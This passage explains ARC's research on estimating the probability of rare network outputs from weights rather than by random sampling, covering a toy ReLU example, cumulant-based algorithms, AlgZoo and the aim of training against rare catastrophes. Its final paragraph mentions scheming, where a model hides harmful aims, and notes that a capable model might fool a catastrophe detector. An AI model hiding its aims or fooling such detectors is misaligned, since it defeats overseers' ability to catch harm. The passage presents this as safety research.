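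The intended use is training against rare catastrophes. Suppose a detector reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the network's structure shows that the conditions are independent, the joint probability is $10^{-18}$. Random testing would need about $10^{18}$ runs to see one such report, but estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million runs. ARC plans to train a model until its estimated rate of catastrophe is acceptably low.

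The toy network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ shows how a network's average output can be calculated from its weights. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent standard normal variables, each ReLU's input is normal with variance 2, and its average output is $1/\sqrt{\pi}$. The network's average output is therefore $2/\sqrt{\pi} \approx 1.128$. Random testing would need about 14,000 runs to estimate this average with a typical error of 0.01.

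In deeper networks, the values after the first layer are no longer normally distributed. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes each layer by its averages, its covariances and higher-order quantities called cumulants, which measure departures from a normal distribution. The algorithm computes exactly how a linear layer changes these quantities. It approximates the effect of an activation using only the first few terms of a series of polynomials.

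They proved that, for networks of width $n$ with random weights and fixed depth, their best algorithm reaches a mean squared error of order $\epsilon^2$ in time proportional to $n/\epsilon^2$, provided $\epsilon$ is at most of order $1/n$. Random testing takes time proportional to $n^2/\epsilon^2$ to reach the same error. On ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the algorithms beat random testing across seven orders of magnitude of computing budget, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. The advantage was larger for rarer events.

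Width makes these estimates more accurate because many small independent effects average out, although it loosens worst-case bounds. Depth still makes them less accurate. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the relative error grows at most like $(L/n)^K$, where $L$ is the number of hidden layers, $n$ is the width, and $K$ is the highest order of cumulant that the algorithm tracks. Their theorems assume polynomial activations, but they expect the theorems to extend to other activations, and the experiments with ReLU support this. The nonlinearity therefore seems to matter less for these estimates than for exact proofs.

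Trained networks are much harder than random ones, because training creates dependencies that random weights lack. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of small trained models for testing such methods. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to match random testing on most of the larger models, including one with just 432 parameters. The talk *Low probability estimation* discusses earlier experiments on small transformers, in which methods that used the model's internals beat simple random testing but not the best methods that only ran the model.

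An estimate can also miss a danger that its explanation leaves out. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* asks how an explanation would reliably cover scheming, where a model hides harmful aims, if scheming contributes nothing to the model's measured performance. In a 2026 comment, someone who had returned to ARC said the group now has much clearer answers to most such questions. Even a perfect estimator would need a detector that recognizes catastrophes, and ARC acknowledges that a sufficiently capable model might fool the detector.
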